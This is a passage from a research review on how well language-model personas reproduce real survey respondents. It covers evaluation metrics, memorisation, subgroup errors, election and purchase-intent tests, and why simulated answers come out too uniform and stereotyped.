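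The random answers do better than A on all three. For this reason, *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025), a collection of 20 human datasets for testing simulations, scores models against random guessing. The score is 100 × (1 − the simulation's total variation distance ÷ that of random answers), so 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance. On this question alone, simulation A would score 100 × (1 − 0.40/0.20) = −100. SimBench divides by the random answers' average distance over the whole dataset, because the divisor would be zero on any question where people split evenly. The best of the 45 models tested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8.

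If each persona copies a real person, an evaluator can also count how often the model gives that person's actual answer. This measure can favour a model that represents the population badly. In the example, a model that answered 3 for everyone would be right for 40% of people, but its total variation distance would be 0.60. A model that drew its answers at random in the human proportions would match the population almost perfectly but be right for only 26% of people.

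Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, found the same conflict in practice. They added information to the profiles step by step, and 26% of the steps improved either individual accuracy or the match to the population while worsening the other.

### Subgroups and relations between answers

Errors in different groups can cancel out in the overall figure. Suppose half of a shop's customers are new to chatbots, and 60% of that half would rather talk to a person, compared with 40% of the other customers. If the figures in the synthetic population are 100% and 0%, the overall figure is 50% in both populations. The total variation distance between the real and synthetic answers is 0 overall and 0.40 within each group.

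In *When Synthetic Users Fail*, Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.6 give a probability for each possible answer to questions from the General Social Survey. The model's overall distributions were close to those of real Americans, with an average Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.017. But traits such as political leaning typically explained about 10 percentage points more of the variation in the model's answers than in people's.

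Evaluators need a lot of human data to check whether a simulation misrepresents a subgroup, and the check gets harder as the subgroup gets smaller. Only five of SimBench's 20 datasets had enough participants to divide by even one attribute, and Hu and colleagues left out combinations such as women aged 30 to 49 because the samples would have been too noisy.

A simulation can also match the human answers to each question and still produce respondents whose answers contradict each other. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė generated one set of respondents without a language model, by drawing each answer independently in the same proportions as the human answers. A respondent in this set might say she is devoted to her job in one answer and bored by it in the next. Out of a possible 1, the set scored 0.997 for the distribution of answers and 0.011 for the correlations between them.

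Language models tend to make the opposite mistake and produce people who are too consistent. Among the real employees, those with a better attitude to change were more engaged at work, and the more engaged ones rated their own performance higher. The models generally reproduced the direction of such links, but five of them made the indirect link from attitude to performance four to seven times too strong. The models also produced statistically significant links on four of seven other paths where the real employees showed none, so a researcher exploring the simulated data would find relationships that do not exist.

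### Memorised results

A model may match a survey because the results were in its training text. If that text stated that 62% of a country supports a policy, the model can reproduce the figure without simulating anybody. It would pass the validation but might fail on a new question, which is usually the one the evaluator cares about. Larooij and Törnberg warn that the same applies to simulated societies. Researchers often count it as a success when their agents form echo chambers, but descriptions of echo chambers were probably in the model's training text too.

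One test is whether the model can recite the material. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found that their models reproduced at most 4.7% of the questionnaire's items word for word, and that models with better recall did not score higher. This makes crude copying unlikely, but a model can learn a finding without remembering the wording of the questions.

Another way to limit the effect of recall is to test models on something that published reports seldom contain. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* (2026) tests whether models can predict a person's answers about one attitude or trait from information about that person's other attitudes or traits. Reports usually give only totals, so a model has less to reproduce from its training data, although the individual records may also be online.

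The only sure way to rule out memorised results is to make the predictions before the results exist. Bafna and colleagues did this with the Baltimore survey. They gave GPT-4.1 each person's demographic profile and answers to 258 questions from 2025, and publicly registered its predictions on July 8, 2026, before the new survey began. After 1,161 residents had answered, the researchers ranked the questions by average predicted answer and by average actual answer. The correlation between the two rankings was 0.71, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Two simple statistical methods that used only the 2025 answers reached 0.22 and 0.19.

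Ten of the 22 questions had appeared in the 2024 survey, so the model might have known something about those. Without them, the correlation rose to 0.80. This is good evidence that the model was not just remembering, but with only 22 questions the main result is imprecise, with a 95% interval from 0.34 to 0.90.

A model can still use knowledge that the simulated person shouldn't have, even when the questions are new. GPT-4.1 predicted that 4% of residents would know nothing about a Baltimore neighbourhood called Homeland, but the real figure was 56%.

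Telling a persona that it doesn't know something only partly helps. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) paired obscure real items with invented ones that had similar names, such as psyllium husk and "Psyllyer humb". They told personas that they had never heard of the real item, and the personas always agreed when asked. But the personas still rated real items with favourable facts on record higher than the invented ones, by an average of 0.32 points on a seven-point scale across five models from the GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.5 families. So an evaluator can't rely on asking a persona what it knows. However, real people might also prefer the sound of a real name, and the study had no human ratings for comparison.

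### Human ceilings and simple baselines

To find the human ceiling for the Baltimore survey, Bafna and colleagues split the respondents into two random halves 1,000 times and measured how well one half predicted the other. They then compared the model with half the respondents in the same way.

| Ranking of the questions by | Correlation between two human halves | Correlation between the model and one half |
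|---|---|---|
| Average answer | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| Variance of answers | 0.92 | 0.30 |
| Difference between city and county residents | 0.88 | 0.82 |
| Difference between Black and White residents | 0.87 | 0.68 |
| Difference between full-time employed and unemployed residents | 0.55 | 0.51 |
| Difference between conservatives and liberals | 0.35 | 0.03 |

The model's 0.51 for employment is much closer to its human ceiling, the agreement between two halves of the real sample, than its 0.71 for average answers is to the ceiling for those. The survey included only 51 unemployed people, so the two halves gave different estimates of how unemployed people differ from workers. For average answers, the halves matched almost perfectly, so nearly all of the shortfall is the model's error.

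The score of real people, which serves as the ceiling for a simulation, should come from a sample of the same size as the simulation. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė combined five measures into a score from 0 to 1. The best model, MiniMax-M3, simulated 100 people and scored 0.814, while the real answers of those same 100 people scored 0.886. The gap looks much smaller when the model is compared with a held-out group of 53 real employees, who scored 0.825. However, the 100 people were also part of the reference sample, which favors their score, so a fair ceiling for predicting new people may lie between the two figures.

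Evaluators also need a simple baseline to compare a simulation against. A statistical generator with no language model, fitted to the other 163 employees, scored 0.824, about the same as MiniMax-M3. Chen and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.6 guessed about 59% of individual answers in the General Social Survey correctly. A lookup table of the most common answer among people with the same demographics did just as well. Such baselines need human answers to the same questions, so they can't replace a simulation where no such answers exist. Where evaluators did have answers to check against, the baselines show how little the language model added.

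### Why more simulated people do not remove bias

Adding simulated people reduces random noise but not the model's systematic errors. In simulation A, 80% of simulated people choose the middle answer, when the true figure is 40%. The standard error of that 80% is 4 percentage points with 100 simulated respondents and 0.4 with 10,000. The estimate is about 40 points too high either way, but the larger sample's smaller margin of error makes it look more reliable.

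Wang and colleagues compared simulated populations of different sizes with three established surveys and a set of Chinese social media posts. As they added simulated people, the total variation distance between the simulated and real distributions fell at first, then levelled off at around 50 to 100 people. For GPT-4.1's simulation of which party Germans feel closest to, the distance was 0.23 with 10 people, 0.17 with 100 and 0.16 with 250. When they sampled real people's answers in the same way, the distance kept falling towards zero. Giving the simulated people fuller profiles reduced the remaining error more than adding people did.

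The figure of 50 to 100 applies to the overall answers to a single question, so an evaluator studying subgroups would need more. Small samples can also hide a simulation's faults. On three of Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė's measures, the best language model and the statistical generator tied at 0.69 with 10 simulated respondents. With 200, the generator reached 0.82 and the language model 0.74.

### How often researchers check

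Researchers seldom report even the basic checks. Only 35% of the persona studies that Batzner and colleagues reviewed discussed representativeness, which requires much less than measuring it. The 43% that targeted a general population had nothing definite to compare their personas with. The review covered only papers from leading AI conferences with "persona" in the title or abstract, so survey researchers who use other terms may report these checks more often.

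Batzner and colleagues sort the personas into five types:

- first-person statements, such as "I am a woman. I have 2 kids"
- instructions to the model, such as "You are a conservative person"
- stated preferences, such as a love of Disney World
- personas inferred from real conversations
- records of survey responses.

The type of persona affects which checks are possible. An evaluator can compare a persona built from a survey record with the answers of the person behind it, but an invented persona, such as a Disney fan, has no specific person to compare it with. Most studies that used conversations as a source relied on modified versions of one existing dataset, PersonaChat, although conversations look like the most realistic source.

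To make such choices visible, Batzner and colleagues propose a checklist with six dimensions.

| Dimension | What researchers should report |
|---|---|
| Application | The task, the capability under test and the setting |
| Population | The target population, the attributes included and the type of persona |
| Data source | Where the personas come from and how the researchers built them |
| Ecological validity | Whether the personas match the relevant users, rest on real data and interact as people do |
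| Reproducibility | The code, the full set of personas and the documentation |
| Generalisability | Baselines, comparisons between groups, funding, ethics, limitations and the researchers' own backgrounds |

The checklist sets no minimum standard for passing an item. Researchers could tick the item on representativeness after comparing only the synthetic population's share of women with census figures, so readers still need to find out which check they ran.

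## How well do simulated respondents reproduce real people's answers?

Simulated respondents often come within a few percentage points of the overall result on questions that pollsters ask regularly. They do much worse on new questions and small groups, and they rarely predict a particular person's answer better than simple statistics do.

### Two early studies

Argyle and colleagues (2023), in *Out of One, Many*, gave the language model GPT-3 written profiles of thousands of real people from the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. GPT-3 predicted how each person had voted between 2012 and 2020 and was right about 90% of the time. Argyle and colleagues called such simulated respondents "silicon samples" and thought they could approximate the opinions of many different groups.

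Bisbee and colleagues (2024), in *Synthetic Replacements for Human Survey Data*, warned against using simulated respondents in place of real ones. They had ChatGPT 3.5 Turbo adopt personas matched to real survey respondents and rate each persona's feelings towards social and political groups. The average ratings were close to the real ones, but individual ratings varied much less, and the links between people's characteristics and their ratings often differed from the real links. Results from the same prompt also changed over three months.

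The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. The profiles that Argyle and colleagues used included party and ideology, which almost determine how an American votes, so GPT-3 had little left to infer. They are much weaker predictors of, for example, how warmly someone feels towards a particular religious group. Bisbee and colleagues also added checks on spread and correlation, which a simulation can fail even when it gets most votes and most averages right.

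### Pew's digital twins

In September 2026, the Pew Research Center, a well-known US polling organisation, published *Can AI Stand In for Human Survey-Takers?* and answered "Not really". Pew used digital twins, which are simulated respondents that each copy one real person. The model receives detailed information about that person and answers new questions in their place.

Pew compared AI-generated answers with the results of high-quality opinion polls. Its researchers looked separately at "timely and topical" questions and at factual knowledge, and checked how much the results depended on the AI model. They judged synthetic surveys to be a poor guide to public opinion, with particularly large errors for some groups, including Republicans and Black adults.

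Pew reports in *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion* (2026) that the twins also exaggerated the differences between demographic groups and made some answers look nearly universal. These errors are worse than a general inaccuracy of the same size because they mislead in a particular direction. If 70% of a group supports a policy and the synthetic poll shows 98%, a reader would conclude that almost no one in the group disagrees.

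Pew has a stake in the outcome, since it polls real people and considers speaking to the public essential to measuring opinion. But academic researchers have found similar results. Chen and colleagues tested Claude Haiku 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and two Llama models on the General Social Survey, a regular survey of American attitudes. Political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in confidence in banks among real Americans, but up to about 67% in the simulated answers. The larger models' answers were at least as stereotyped as those of the smallest model.

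Chen and colleagues also worked out how this would affect a decision, such as when a marketing team uses a synthetic survey to find the group most receptive to a product. The models made the gaps between groups two to four times as large as they really were, and the team would have picked the wrong group in about half of the US cases.

The errors are often largest for unusual combinations of traits. Kennedy, Shor and Austin (2026) found that models were substantially less accurate for less common groups such as Black Republicans, who belong to both groups that Pew singled out. This makes it less likely that simulation will be most useful for people whom pollsters struggle to reach. Kennedy and colleagues also found that changing only the order of the facts models were given about respondents could shift the overall estimate of public opinion by ten points or more.

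### The 2026 Senate elections

When a model is tested against past polls, the results may already be in its training data. *Did Synthetic "Polls" Beat Real Surveys in the 2026 Senate Elections?* (2026) describes how Verasight, a survey company, avoided this problem by using GPT-6-sol, an OpenAI model, to forecast 14 competitive US Senate races five weeks before the November 2026 election.

For each state, Verasight drew 1,000 personas from a table of 21 million voter types, which it had calibrated to the 2024 election results and Pew's national figures on party identification. GPT-6-sol then supplied probabilities for how each persona would vote. Verasight checked the resulting forecasts and the same day's polling averages against preliminary election results.

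| | Synthetic polls | Polling averages |
|---|---|---|
| Typical error in the margin between the parties | 8.3 points | 6.4 points |
| Average lean towards the Republicans | 5.7 points | 3.8 points |
| Typical error once the lean is removed | 6.0 points | 5.1 points |
| Winners called correctly | 9 of 14 | 10 of 14 |

The typical error here is the square root of the average squared error across races (the root-mean-square error), so large misses count for more. The third row of the table follows from the first two. For the synthetic polls, √(8.3² − 5.7²) is 6.0. Removing the lean cuts the gap between the two methods from 1.9 points to about 0.9, so roughly half of the synthetic polls' disadvantage came from their larger average lean towards the Republicans. Calibrating the personas to 2024, a good year for Republicans, may have contributed to that lean.

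Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it benefits when synthetic ones fall short. But it finalized the forecasts before the vote, which left little room to tilt the result afterwards. A bigger problem is that the 14 races took place on the same day under the same national mood, so they amount to much less than 14 independent tests. The real polls weren't impressive either, calling only one more winner than the synthetic forecasts. Still, the test shows that one of the strongest available models did not beat ordinary polling averages, even in a setup that Verasight calls arguably a best case for the method.

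Verasight also compared simulated results for groups of voters with estimates from a CNN poll of voters. The simulation usually got the direction of the differences between groups right, with a correlation of 0.79, but it made them too small. It did worst with young people, independents and people who had not voted in 2024. In an earlier study, *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, Verasight likewise found that a digital-twin system called THESEUS pulled every party group towards an even split.

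This is the opposite of what Pew found. One possible reason is how the researchers collected the answers. Suppose a model puts the chance that a certain kind of Republican supports a policy at 70%. If it has to pick one answer, it may pick "support" for every such persona, making the group look unanimous. If it reports the probability instead, the group's support comes out at 70%, or closer to 50% if the model hedges. Verasight collected probabilities in the Senate test.

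That can't be the whole explanation, because Chen and colleagues used both formats and found exaggeration throughout. The survey question probably matters too. Party determines Americans' votes so strongly that a model can hardly overstate the link, but it can overstate the link between party and confidence in banks by much more. So an evaluator can't assume that a simulation exaggerates group differences and shrink them all by a fixed amount, because on some questions this would increase the error.

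### Copies of particular people

The best-known favourable result comes from *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park et al., 2024). The researchers interviewed 1,052 people for two hours each and built an agent from each transcript. They then gave the agents the General Social Survey and compared each agent's answers with those of the person it simulated. The people also took the survey again two weeks later, and the consistency of their own answers served as a ceiling for the agents' accuracy.

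Reports of this study give its main result as either 83% or 85%, both relative to the human ceiling. The 2024 version gives 85%, and *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) quotes that figure in its review of the field. A later version gives 83% for agents built from the interviews alone.

Toubia and colleagues (2025) did something similar with 2,058 people, but built their digital twins from answers to about 500 questions instead of interviews. The twins' accuracy, again measured relative to how consistently people repeated their own answers, was 88%. Peng and colleagues (2025) report in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* that the twins got about 72% of the answers right, which suggests that people repeated about 82% of their own answers (72 / 0.88).

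Relative accuracy can be high even if a twin captures nothing about the individual. Suppose 80% of people answer "yes" to a question, and people repeat their own answers 90% of the time. A twin that says "yes" for everyone is right 80% of the time, so its relative accuracy is 89% (80/90). Its answers would not correlate with people's, because correlation depends on differences between people and the twin gives everyone the same answer.

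Peng and colleagues ran 19 preregistered studies, with 164 outcomes, comparing people's answers with those of their digital twins. The correlation was low, averaging 0.20 according to *Synthetic respondents*, an online collection of research notes. The twins also varied significantly less than the people did on 94% of the outcomes. The studies covered a wider range of outcomes than a standard survey, so they are a better guide to how well twins can answer questions that the people themselves have never been asked.

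Interviews are still useful, since age and region alone don't reveal a person's views. But anyone who cites a relative accuracy of 85% should also report how accurate a model is without any personal information.

### Purchase intentions

Companies often want to know which of several products people like best, which doesn't require predicting each person's answers. In *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings*, Maier and colleagues (2025) tested simulated shoppers on 57 surveys about personal care products, with 9,300 human responses. The researchers came from the consumer goods company Colgate-Palmolive and the consultancy PyMC Labs.

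When the researchers asked a model directly for a rating from 1 to 5, the distribution of ratings was unrealistic. So they had the model describe in its own words how likely it was to buy the product. Software then compared this text with reference statements for the five ratings, such as a sentence expressing a firm intention to buy, and spread the answer over the ratings according to how similar the text was to each statement. A lukewarm reply might count partly as a 3 and partly as a 4.

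With this method, the simulated shoppers reached 90% of the reliability people show when researchers repeat the survey, and the distributions of their answers were much closer to the human ones. This is strong evidence that some of the apparent failings of simulated respondents come from how researchers ask the question. But the case was favourable, because people discuss familiar products like toothpaste and soap at length online, and the test was whether the model could reproduce what people say they would buy, which is easier to check than what they do buy. The method's developers, a consultancy and a company that could save money on consumer surveys, also have a commercial interest in it.

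### A model of European populations

Imam (2026), in *Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations*, predicts the answers of groups instead of simulating individuals. He trained an open-weight language model on more than 12 million published survey results for groups in about 40 countries, such as the answers of women aged 30 to 44 to a particular question. The model receives the national result and predicts how a given group's result differs from it.

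In recent opinion surveys, 382 differences between a group and its country were too large to be sampling noise. Imam's model got the direction of 84% of them right, compared with 77% for a statistical model that assumed each group would differ from its country as it typically had on earlier questions. Two much larger general-purpose models, Claude Opus 5 and 5.5, did about as well as Imam's when given the same national results.

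The size of the gain is easier to judge from the total variation distance, which is the share of simulated answers that would have to change to match the distribution of real answers. The test questions were not in the model's training data, though almost all came from surveys whose other questions were.

| Prediction for each group | Average distance from the real answers |
|---|---|
| The national result, unchanged | 5.6% |
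| Statistical model | 5.1% |
| Imam's model | 4.5% |

So most of the accuracy comes from the national result, which is taken from a real survey. The language model improves on it by about one percentage point. The model is useful to a public authority that has a national survey and wants a breakdown by age, but it doesn't replace the survey.

Imam used the model to predict how passengers would react to a planned metro closure, and the results depended heavily on this starting point. A standard transport-planning formula predicts that 9.3% of the affected riders would change their behaviour. The model predicted 11.8% when it could start from this formula and 45% when it had no starting point. Without one, its answers also barely depended on how long the delay was. The closure has not happened yet, so nobody knows the right figure, but it is not believable that riders would respond to a two-minute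 delay much as they would to a long one.

The model's advantage also shrinks on newer surveys and questions. On surveys conducted after the underlying language model was released, Imam's model was less accurate than a baseline that assumed each group's last known gap from the national result still held. It was also less accurate than the Claude models, both on these surveys and on questions with new wording. Imam, who founded the company that sells the model, doesn't disclose its data sources or training details, so other researchers can't reproduce the results exactly.

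### Experiments

In an experiment, researchers might give different groups of people different texts and compare their answers. A simulation has to predict the effect, which is the difference the text makes to the answers, so errors that are the same in every group can cancel out.

Hullman and colleagues compare two large studies of this question. Hewitt and colleagues (2024) had language models predict the results of 70 preregistered survey experiments, and the predicted effects had a correlation of about 0.85 with the real ones. Cui and colleagues (2025) simulated 156 published experiments from psychology and management research and found a correlation of only about 0.5. In both studies, the models overestimated the effects.

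The choice of experiments probably explains part of the difference. The first study drew its experiments from a single US programme for survey experiments. Participants mostly read a short text and answered questions about it, which is close to what a language model does. A correlation also depends on how much the effects differ from one another, because very different effects are easier to rank correctly than similar ones.

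Cui and colleagues also counted how often the simulation led to the same conclusion as the original experiment. The models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in people.

Suppose a researcher simulates 100 experiments, and the text has a real effect in half of them. If one model reached both of these upper figures, it would report about 41 of the 50 real effects and about 42 effects that don't exist. The researcher could then learn nothing from a significant result about whether the effect is real. Actual performance may be a little better, because the two figures are maximums across models and some of the original experiments may have been too small to detect a real effect. But it would have to be much better before researchers could treat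 a significant result from simulated participants as a finding.

This is consistent with the high correlation in the first study, because a model can be good at predicting which of ten messages will persuade people most and still fail to predict whether the weakest has any effect. Hullman and colleagues therefore see a role for simulation in choosing which experiments to run on people, but argue that it can't confirm a hypothesis without human data and a statistical correction.

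### Which questions, groups and countries go wrong

Accuracy depends most on how familiar the question is. THESEUS came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of President Trump and within 1.8 points on which party people would vote for in Congress. On newer questions or those that had drawn less attention, the error reached 12.8 points. Verasight tried newer models, combinations of models and live news, but none helped. Raising the number of simulated respondents from 500 to 5,000 reduced the error from 6.8 to 6.7 points.

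Training a model on survey data doesn't remove the problem. Kim and Lee (2024) trained one on the General Social Survey and tested how well it could tell people who would agree with a statement from people who wouldn't. According to *Synthetic respondents*, it scored 0.87 on questions in its training data and 0.73 on new ones, where 0.5 is guessing. So the model keeps some of its skill on new questions but loses much of it. Bafna and colleagues' predictions for a survey in Baltimore are consistent with this. GPT-4.1 ranked the new questions fairly well but got the spread of answers wrong on nearly all of them.

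The type of question matters too, though the evidence is patchier. *Emulating Public Opinion* (González-Bustamante, Verelst and Cisternas, 2025) compared simulated Chileans' answers with those of 1,482 people interviewed at home in 2024. The simulation was more than 90% accurate on some questions about trust in institutions such as the police, the courts and political parties. It was noticeably less accurate on ratings of the country's economic situation.

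An accuracy of 90% is higher than the rate at which people in the twin study repeated their own answers. Much of that accuracy may therefore come from questions on which most Chileans agree, such as whether they trust political parties. A model can answer those correctly without distinguishing between people. A consulting firm helped fund the study, which tested models from 2024 and early 2025.

Simulated respondents can be accurate overall but much less accurate within subgroups. Verasight's first simulations came within four points of the real result on common political questions, according to *Synthetic Sampling Report IV*, but the error within subgroups averaged 10 points and reached 30 for the smallest groups. The groups with the worst results vary between studies. They were Republicans and Black adults in Pew's study, and young people and independents in Verasight's Senate test, while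 the Chilean simulation was most accurate for people aged 45 to 59. For the groups it simulates worst, the model probably has either little text to go on or no strong cue such as party membership.

Adding more attributes to a persona doesn't reliably improve the match for underrepresented groups. *Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) compares real Americans' survey answers with those of two small models, Llama-2-13B and Qwen3-4B. Each model answered the same questions with and without a persona of up to eight attributes, such as age, income and religion. Overall, the personas brought no clear improvement and often made the match worse, with the largest distortions in a few questions and in underrepresented groups. Stronger models may follow a persona more closely, but that can also lead to more stereotyping.

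Results get worse outside the US. When Chen and colleagues moved from American attitudes to World Values Survey data from 63 countries, every model was 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate than simple demographic baselines. In most cases, the models would also have picked the wrong group to target. Up to 41% of the time, they produced a split between groups that doesn't exist among real people.

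One possible reason comes from Wang (2026), cited by Imam, which found in tests on the European Social Survey that models relied on an assumption about the respondent's country and did not revise it when given further details about the person. A simulated Norwegian would then mostly reflect a stereotype of Norway, whatever else the persona includes.

### Simulated opinion as a yardstick for AI models

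Researchers also use survey answers to measure an AI model's own opinions. Santurkar and colleagues (2023) compared the answers of language models with those of real Americans and found that the models were closer to some groups than to others. If an evaluator replaces the real Americans with simulated ones, the answers used for comparison will contain every error in the simulation.

In an invented example, an evaluator wants to know which of two AI models better reflects Republican opinion. Among real Republicans, 60% support a policy, but the simulation puts support at 95%. On a yes-or-no question, the total variation distance is the difference between the two percentages, which here is 35 points.

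| | Answers in favour | Distance from real Republicans | Distance from simulated Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 62% | 0.02 | 0.33 |
| Model B | 90% | 0.30 | 0.05 |

Model A is almost exactly right, but the evaluator would choose Model B, which caricatures Republicans. A developer who trained a model to match the simulated answers would be training it to stereotype. If the simulation instead understated the differences between groups, as Verasight's did, a model that gave everyone the same moderate answer would look more representative than it is.

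The comparison is also biased if the model being tested is the same as, or closely related to, the model simulating the public. The two would probably make the same mistakes about what Republicans think, and these would count as agreement and inflate the tested model's score.

Even without these problems, both the model's answers and the simulated public's depend on how the prompt is written. Chen and colleagues cite earlier work showing that a model's own survey answers change with the order and labelling of the options. Reordering the facts in the prompt can shift the simulated public's answers by ten points or more. A difference of a few points between an AI model and a simulated group therefore means very little unless it persists across such changes.

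A simulated public is easiest to defend when it is used to estimate overall results on familiar questions, but an evaluator needs it least there, because the General Social Survey and the World Values Survey already publish real answers to hundreds of questions about politics, religion and morality, broken down by group and country. The questions without such data tend to be specific to AI, such as how a chatbot should respond to a user who wants help deceiving a relative. Because these questions are unfamiliar and the evaluator has no real answers to check the simulation against, she needs to ask at least some real people.

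## Why do simulated people come out too alike and too stereotyped?

Simulated people are too alike mainly because language models tend to give each persona its most likely answer, while real people who share a profile often disagree. This tendency can also erase some differences between groups and exaggerate others. Training a model to be a helpful assistant strengthens this tendency. Demographic labels can also lead a model to portray a group as outsiders see it, and a fixed profile contains little information about how a person behaves in different situations.

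### The likeliest answer for every persona

Suppose a shop has three groups of customers of equal size and asks them whether they would accept store credit instead of a refund. The figures are invented.

| Customers | Real share saying yes | Simulated share, if every persona gives its group's likeliest answer |
|---|---|---|
| Regular | 80% | 100% |
| Occasional | 55% | 100% |
| New | 45% | 0% |

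The simulation removes all disagreement within the groups, as may have happened in Pew's synthetic surveys. Regular and occasional customers, who differ by 25 percentage points, give identical answers in the simulation, while occasional and new customers give opposite answers despite differing by only 10 points.

Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, tested whether a model can vary its answers when it should. They asked GPT-4o 200 times for a random whole number from 1 to 100, and 78% of the replies were 42. When they told it to answer A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it always answered A.

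GPT-4o then answered questions from Pew surveys as personas with six demographic attributes. For 57% of the repeated pairs of persona and question, it gave the same answer all 50 times. A persona with six attributes represents everyone who shares them, and those people don't all agree, so its answers should vary. Identical answers would be reasonable if each persona were one particular person, since people mostly repeat their own answers.

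Raising a model's temperature, which makes it choose less likely words more often, does little to make the answers more varied. If the model's internal scores for two answers differ by g, the odds of the higher-scoring answer at temperature T are e^(g/T) to 1. In some of Jang and colleagues' tests, g was about 14, which means odds of over a million to one at a temperature of 1. A 70/30 split would need a temperature of about 17, but the maximum setting is 2.

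### The "Distribution-First" experiment

Özkan (2026), in *Distribution-First Population Simulation*, compared two ways of getting a population's answers from the same model. He started with 2,414 real respondents to the Turkish part of the World Values Survey and turned each one's demographics and answers into a persona. The experiment then went as follows:

1. The model received a scenario with several possible reactions and estimated what share of the population would choose each one. Özkan averaged three such estimates.
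2. The model played 40 of the personas separately, and each chose one reaction. Özkan pooled the 40 choices.
3. He repeated this for four scenarios with five random samples each, which gave 20 cases.

| Average over the 20 cases | Direct estimate | 40 personas pooled |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the commonest answer | 0.36 | 0.69 |
| Entropy | 1.46 | 0.77 |

Entropy measures how evenly the answers are spread. It is the sum of −p × ln(p) over all answers, where p is each answer's share. It is 0 if everyone gives the same answer. A value of 1.46 corresponds to about 4.3 equally popular answers, and 0.77 to about 2.2. Özkan counted a case as collapsed if the share of the most common answer was more than 0.15 higher among the pooled personas than in the direct estimate. 85% of cases met this criterion.

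Both columns are model outputs, so the table can't show which is closer to real people. In a separate test, Özkan compared the two methods with human survey answers, using three models (GLM-5.2, Qwen3.6-35B and Gemma-4-26B). The standard deviation of the personas' answers was 0.40 to 0.56 times that of real people's answers. For direct estimates, it was 1.26 to 1.37 times the human figure. If the same holds for the scenarios, part of the gap in the table is there because the direct estimates are too spread out.

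Özkan also tested the personas on a past national election in Turkey, without telling the model which party each person preferred. The largest party had won 42.6% of the vote, but the personas gave it 88.0%. He argues that the survey lacks what decides many votes, such as feelings about the candidates, so supporters of two very different parties can have nearly the same profile. If the model gives each profile its most likely vote, one of those parties loses most of its supporters. The direct estimate was close to the official result, but the model had probably memorized that result.

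The personas usually agreed most when a scenario had one obviously sensible answer. But they also agreed on matters of taste, and 96% of them made the same choice in a question about food.

### Why individual accuracy can make the population worse

In the shop example, always choosing a group's most likely answer is right for 63% of people, while drawing answers at random in each group's real proportions is right for 56%. But the first method raises the overall share saying yes from the correct 60% to 67%, and gets the share wrong in every group.

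One of the conflicts that Wang and colleagues found shows the same pattern. When they gave Qwen3-235B a quarter of the available attributes instead of an eighth, it correctly predicted more people's answers to a question about immigration. But the share it predicted would answer "quite good" rose from 35% to 44%, further from the 31% of real people who did, and the total variation distance rose from 0.20 to 0.22.

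*Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* found that ordinary statistical predictors, not just language models, produced answers with too little variation. With limited information about a person, the best guess at their answer is a typical one, so some of the lost variation comes from the prediction task itself.

Checking how faithfully a model follows its personas can be misleading in a similar way. In *The Chameleon's Limit* (Xiao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), eight models answered a personality questionnaire as 1,144 personas, each with a low, neutral or high level of every trait. In the models that followed these levels most faithfully, "high" and "low" personas scored more than six standard deviations apart, and for Qwen3-32B the gap was 13.7 standard deviations.

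Xiao and colleagues compare this with differences between human groups, which are usually below 0.5. That comparison is unfair to the models because the personas were assigned to the ends of the scale. If real people were sorted into the top and bottom thirds of a bell-shaped trait, the two groups would be about four standard deviations apart. So the most faithful models still exaggerate, but much less than it appears from that comparison. The study included no leading commercial models such as GPT or Claude.

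### Training for helpfulness

Developers first train a language model to predict text, which produces a base model. They then train the base model to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. People find it annoying when an assistant answers the same question differently each time, but a simulated population needs that variety.

*The Limits of Simulated Societies* (Ziaei, 2026) measured how instruction training affects the spread of simulated answers, using 10,000 answers from the World Values Survey in 12 countries. Answers from personas played by the base model Llama 3.1 70B had 1.22 times the standard deviation of real people's answers. After the first stage of instruction training, this ratio fell to 0.59, while accuracy rose by less than one percentage point. Later stages hardly changed the spread.

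Jang and colleagues found evidence that not all further training has this effect. They asked models for random answers in given proportions and measured the total variation distance between the answers and those proportions. The distance averaged 0.20 for the base version of Qwen2.5, 0.17 for a version with extensive further training on code, and 0.54 for the version trained to follow instructions. In OLMo-2, another family of models, the distance grew at each of three stages of instruction training.

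*The Alignment Tax* (2026) shows a similar narrowing in ordinary answers. In its experiment, the base and instruction-trained versions of Qwen3-14B each answered the same 200 questions ten times. All ten answers were similar on 1% of the questions for the base model and on 28.5% for the instruction-trained model. The questions came from a test of truthfulness, though, where consistent answers may be an improvement.

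Switching to base models does not solve the problem. The base model Ziaei tested varied too much, and its individual predictions were further off than those of most trained models. Xiao and colleagues left base models out because they can't reliably follow a persona. On SimBench, Hu and colleagues' collection of human datasets, base models tended to be more accurate than instruction-trained models on questions that divide people, but less accurate on questions where people agree.

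Removing safety training alone has mixed effects on how much the answers vary. *Silicon Sampling via Cross-Survey Transfer* tested models modified to stop refusing requests. The ratio of the variance in their answers to human variance rose from 0.85 to 0.90 for gpt-oss but fell from 0.67 to 0.45 for Gemma 3.

### An outsider's picture of a group

People rarely state their own race or disability when they write online. Text that does mention a group often comes from someone outside it, so a model told to speak as a blind person may draw on what sighted people write about blindness.

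In *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*, Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) tested whether models simulating a demographic group answer more like its members or like outsiders imagining them. The study had 3,200 participants and covered 16 demographic identities. Some participants answered questions as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would. The researchers used six measures of similarity to compare both sets of answers with those of four models from 2023, including GPT-4.

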